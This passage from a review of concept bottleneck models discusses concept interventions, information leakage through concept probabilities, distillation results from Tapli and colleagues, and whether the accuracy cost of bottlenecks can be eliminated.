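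The annotators' list named six specific types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. A user can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. The CEM's vectors contained the missing information, since a classifier trained on the vectors for the unfamiliar robots identified their foot shape with 99% accuracy. Classifiers trained on familiar robots reached only 30% to 90%, so the CEM had probably never learned to use the information in that form. The CEM matched the ordinary network after a few corrections but didn't beat it.

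With automatic concepts, correcting the models' concept predictions usually made the models less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's concept probabilities to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though the model's answer for each concept stayed the same. The models had evidently been relying on the exact probabilities, which is leakage. The researchers report the same drop on two real datasets.

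Bottlenecks do much better on their other task, in which a model has to decide whether a completed sudoku is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is correct. The model may decline to answer, but must be right on 99% of the boards it does answer. The bottleneck answered 79.8% of boards and the ordinary network 2.6%. Naming concepts made the task learnable here, but the bottleneck also had 27 extra labels for each board, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained on the same labels.

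### Can better training remove the cost?

One view is that bottlenecks lose accuracy because of incomplete concept lists or poor training, both of which can be fixed. Barbiero and colleagues write that interpretable models already perform about as well as black boxes, citing the CEM among others. The opposing view is that many reported gains came from loosening the definition of "concept". Much of the evidence for this comes from Saralajew and colleagues and from Panousis and Marcos, though neither group claims that it explains every gain.

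In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism but still try to reduce the loss of accuracy. They return to the problem that a model can classify accurately with random concepts when its concept layer and label predictor are both linear, as in Label-free CBM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such a model scored over 85% both with random strings of letters as concepts and with terms from Roman law.

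They therefore add a non-linear step to the concept encoder, which lowers accuracy with irrelevant concepts by about 25 points. This makes the choice of concepts matter more, but accuracy with irrelevant concepts must still be above 50%, compared with 1% for guessing.

Tapli and colleagues use distillation to recover accuracy with relevant concepts. They train an unrestricted linear classifier, the teacher, on the same image features. They then train the bottleneck's label predictor to match both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for all classes. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a crow and a 25% chance of being a raven, those probabilities show that the two look alike, which the label "crow" alone doesn't.

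| Dataset | Bottleneck | With distillation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

Poor training therefore explains some of the accuracy loss, but not most of it in these tests. Distillation happens after the concept encoder has been trained, so it can only help the label predictor use information the concept values already contain, including any that has leaked. Tapli and colleagues recommend checking the distilled models for leakage.

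Changing the image-and-text network that scores the concepts mattered more. With the same ResNet backbone, replacing SAIL with SigLIP raised accuracy from 85.56% to 90.12%. With the strongest backbone tested, the bottleneck reached 96.14%, only 0.42 points below the unrestricted classifier's 96.56%. But SigLIP's scores might describe the concepts better or might simply reveal more about the class, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

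The view that the loss in accuracy can be eliminated fits the tasks whose labels follow from the concepts. Flexible models summed digits without a side channel, and the robot bottleneck outperformed the ordinary network once someone corrected its seven concepts. A result on birds also fits this view. When Panousis and Marcos gave their trained attribute predictor a larger CLIP backbone, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.5% and precision rose slightly, so the model became more accurate without making its concepts worse. But this view doesn't explain why Roman law helps to classify photographs, or why replacing a predicted concept with its true value can make an answer worse.

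The sceptical view explains both of those results, the CEM's bypass gap, and the high accuracy of models whose concepts are mostly wrong. It explains the digit and sudoku results less well, because in those tasks concepts that represented what their names described were enough for good accuracy.

On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models lost no accuracy, which suggests that a suitable list of concepts prevents a loss of accuracy. But one of Margeloiu and colleagues' joint models did almost as well with a single concept, so good accuracy on that task doesn't show that the other nine contributed to it.
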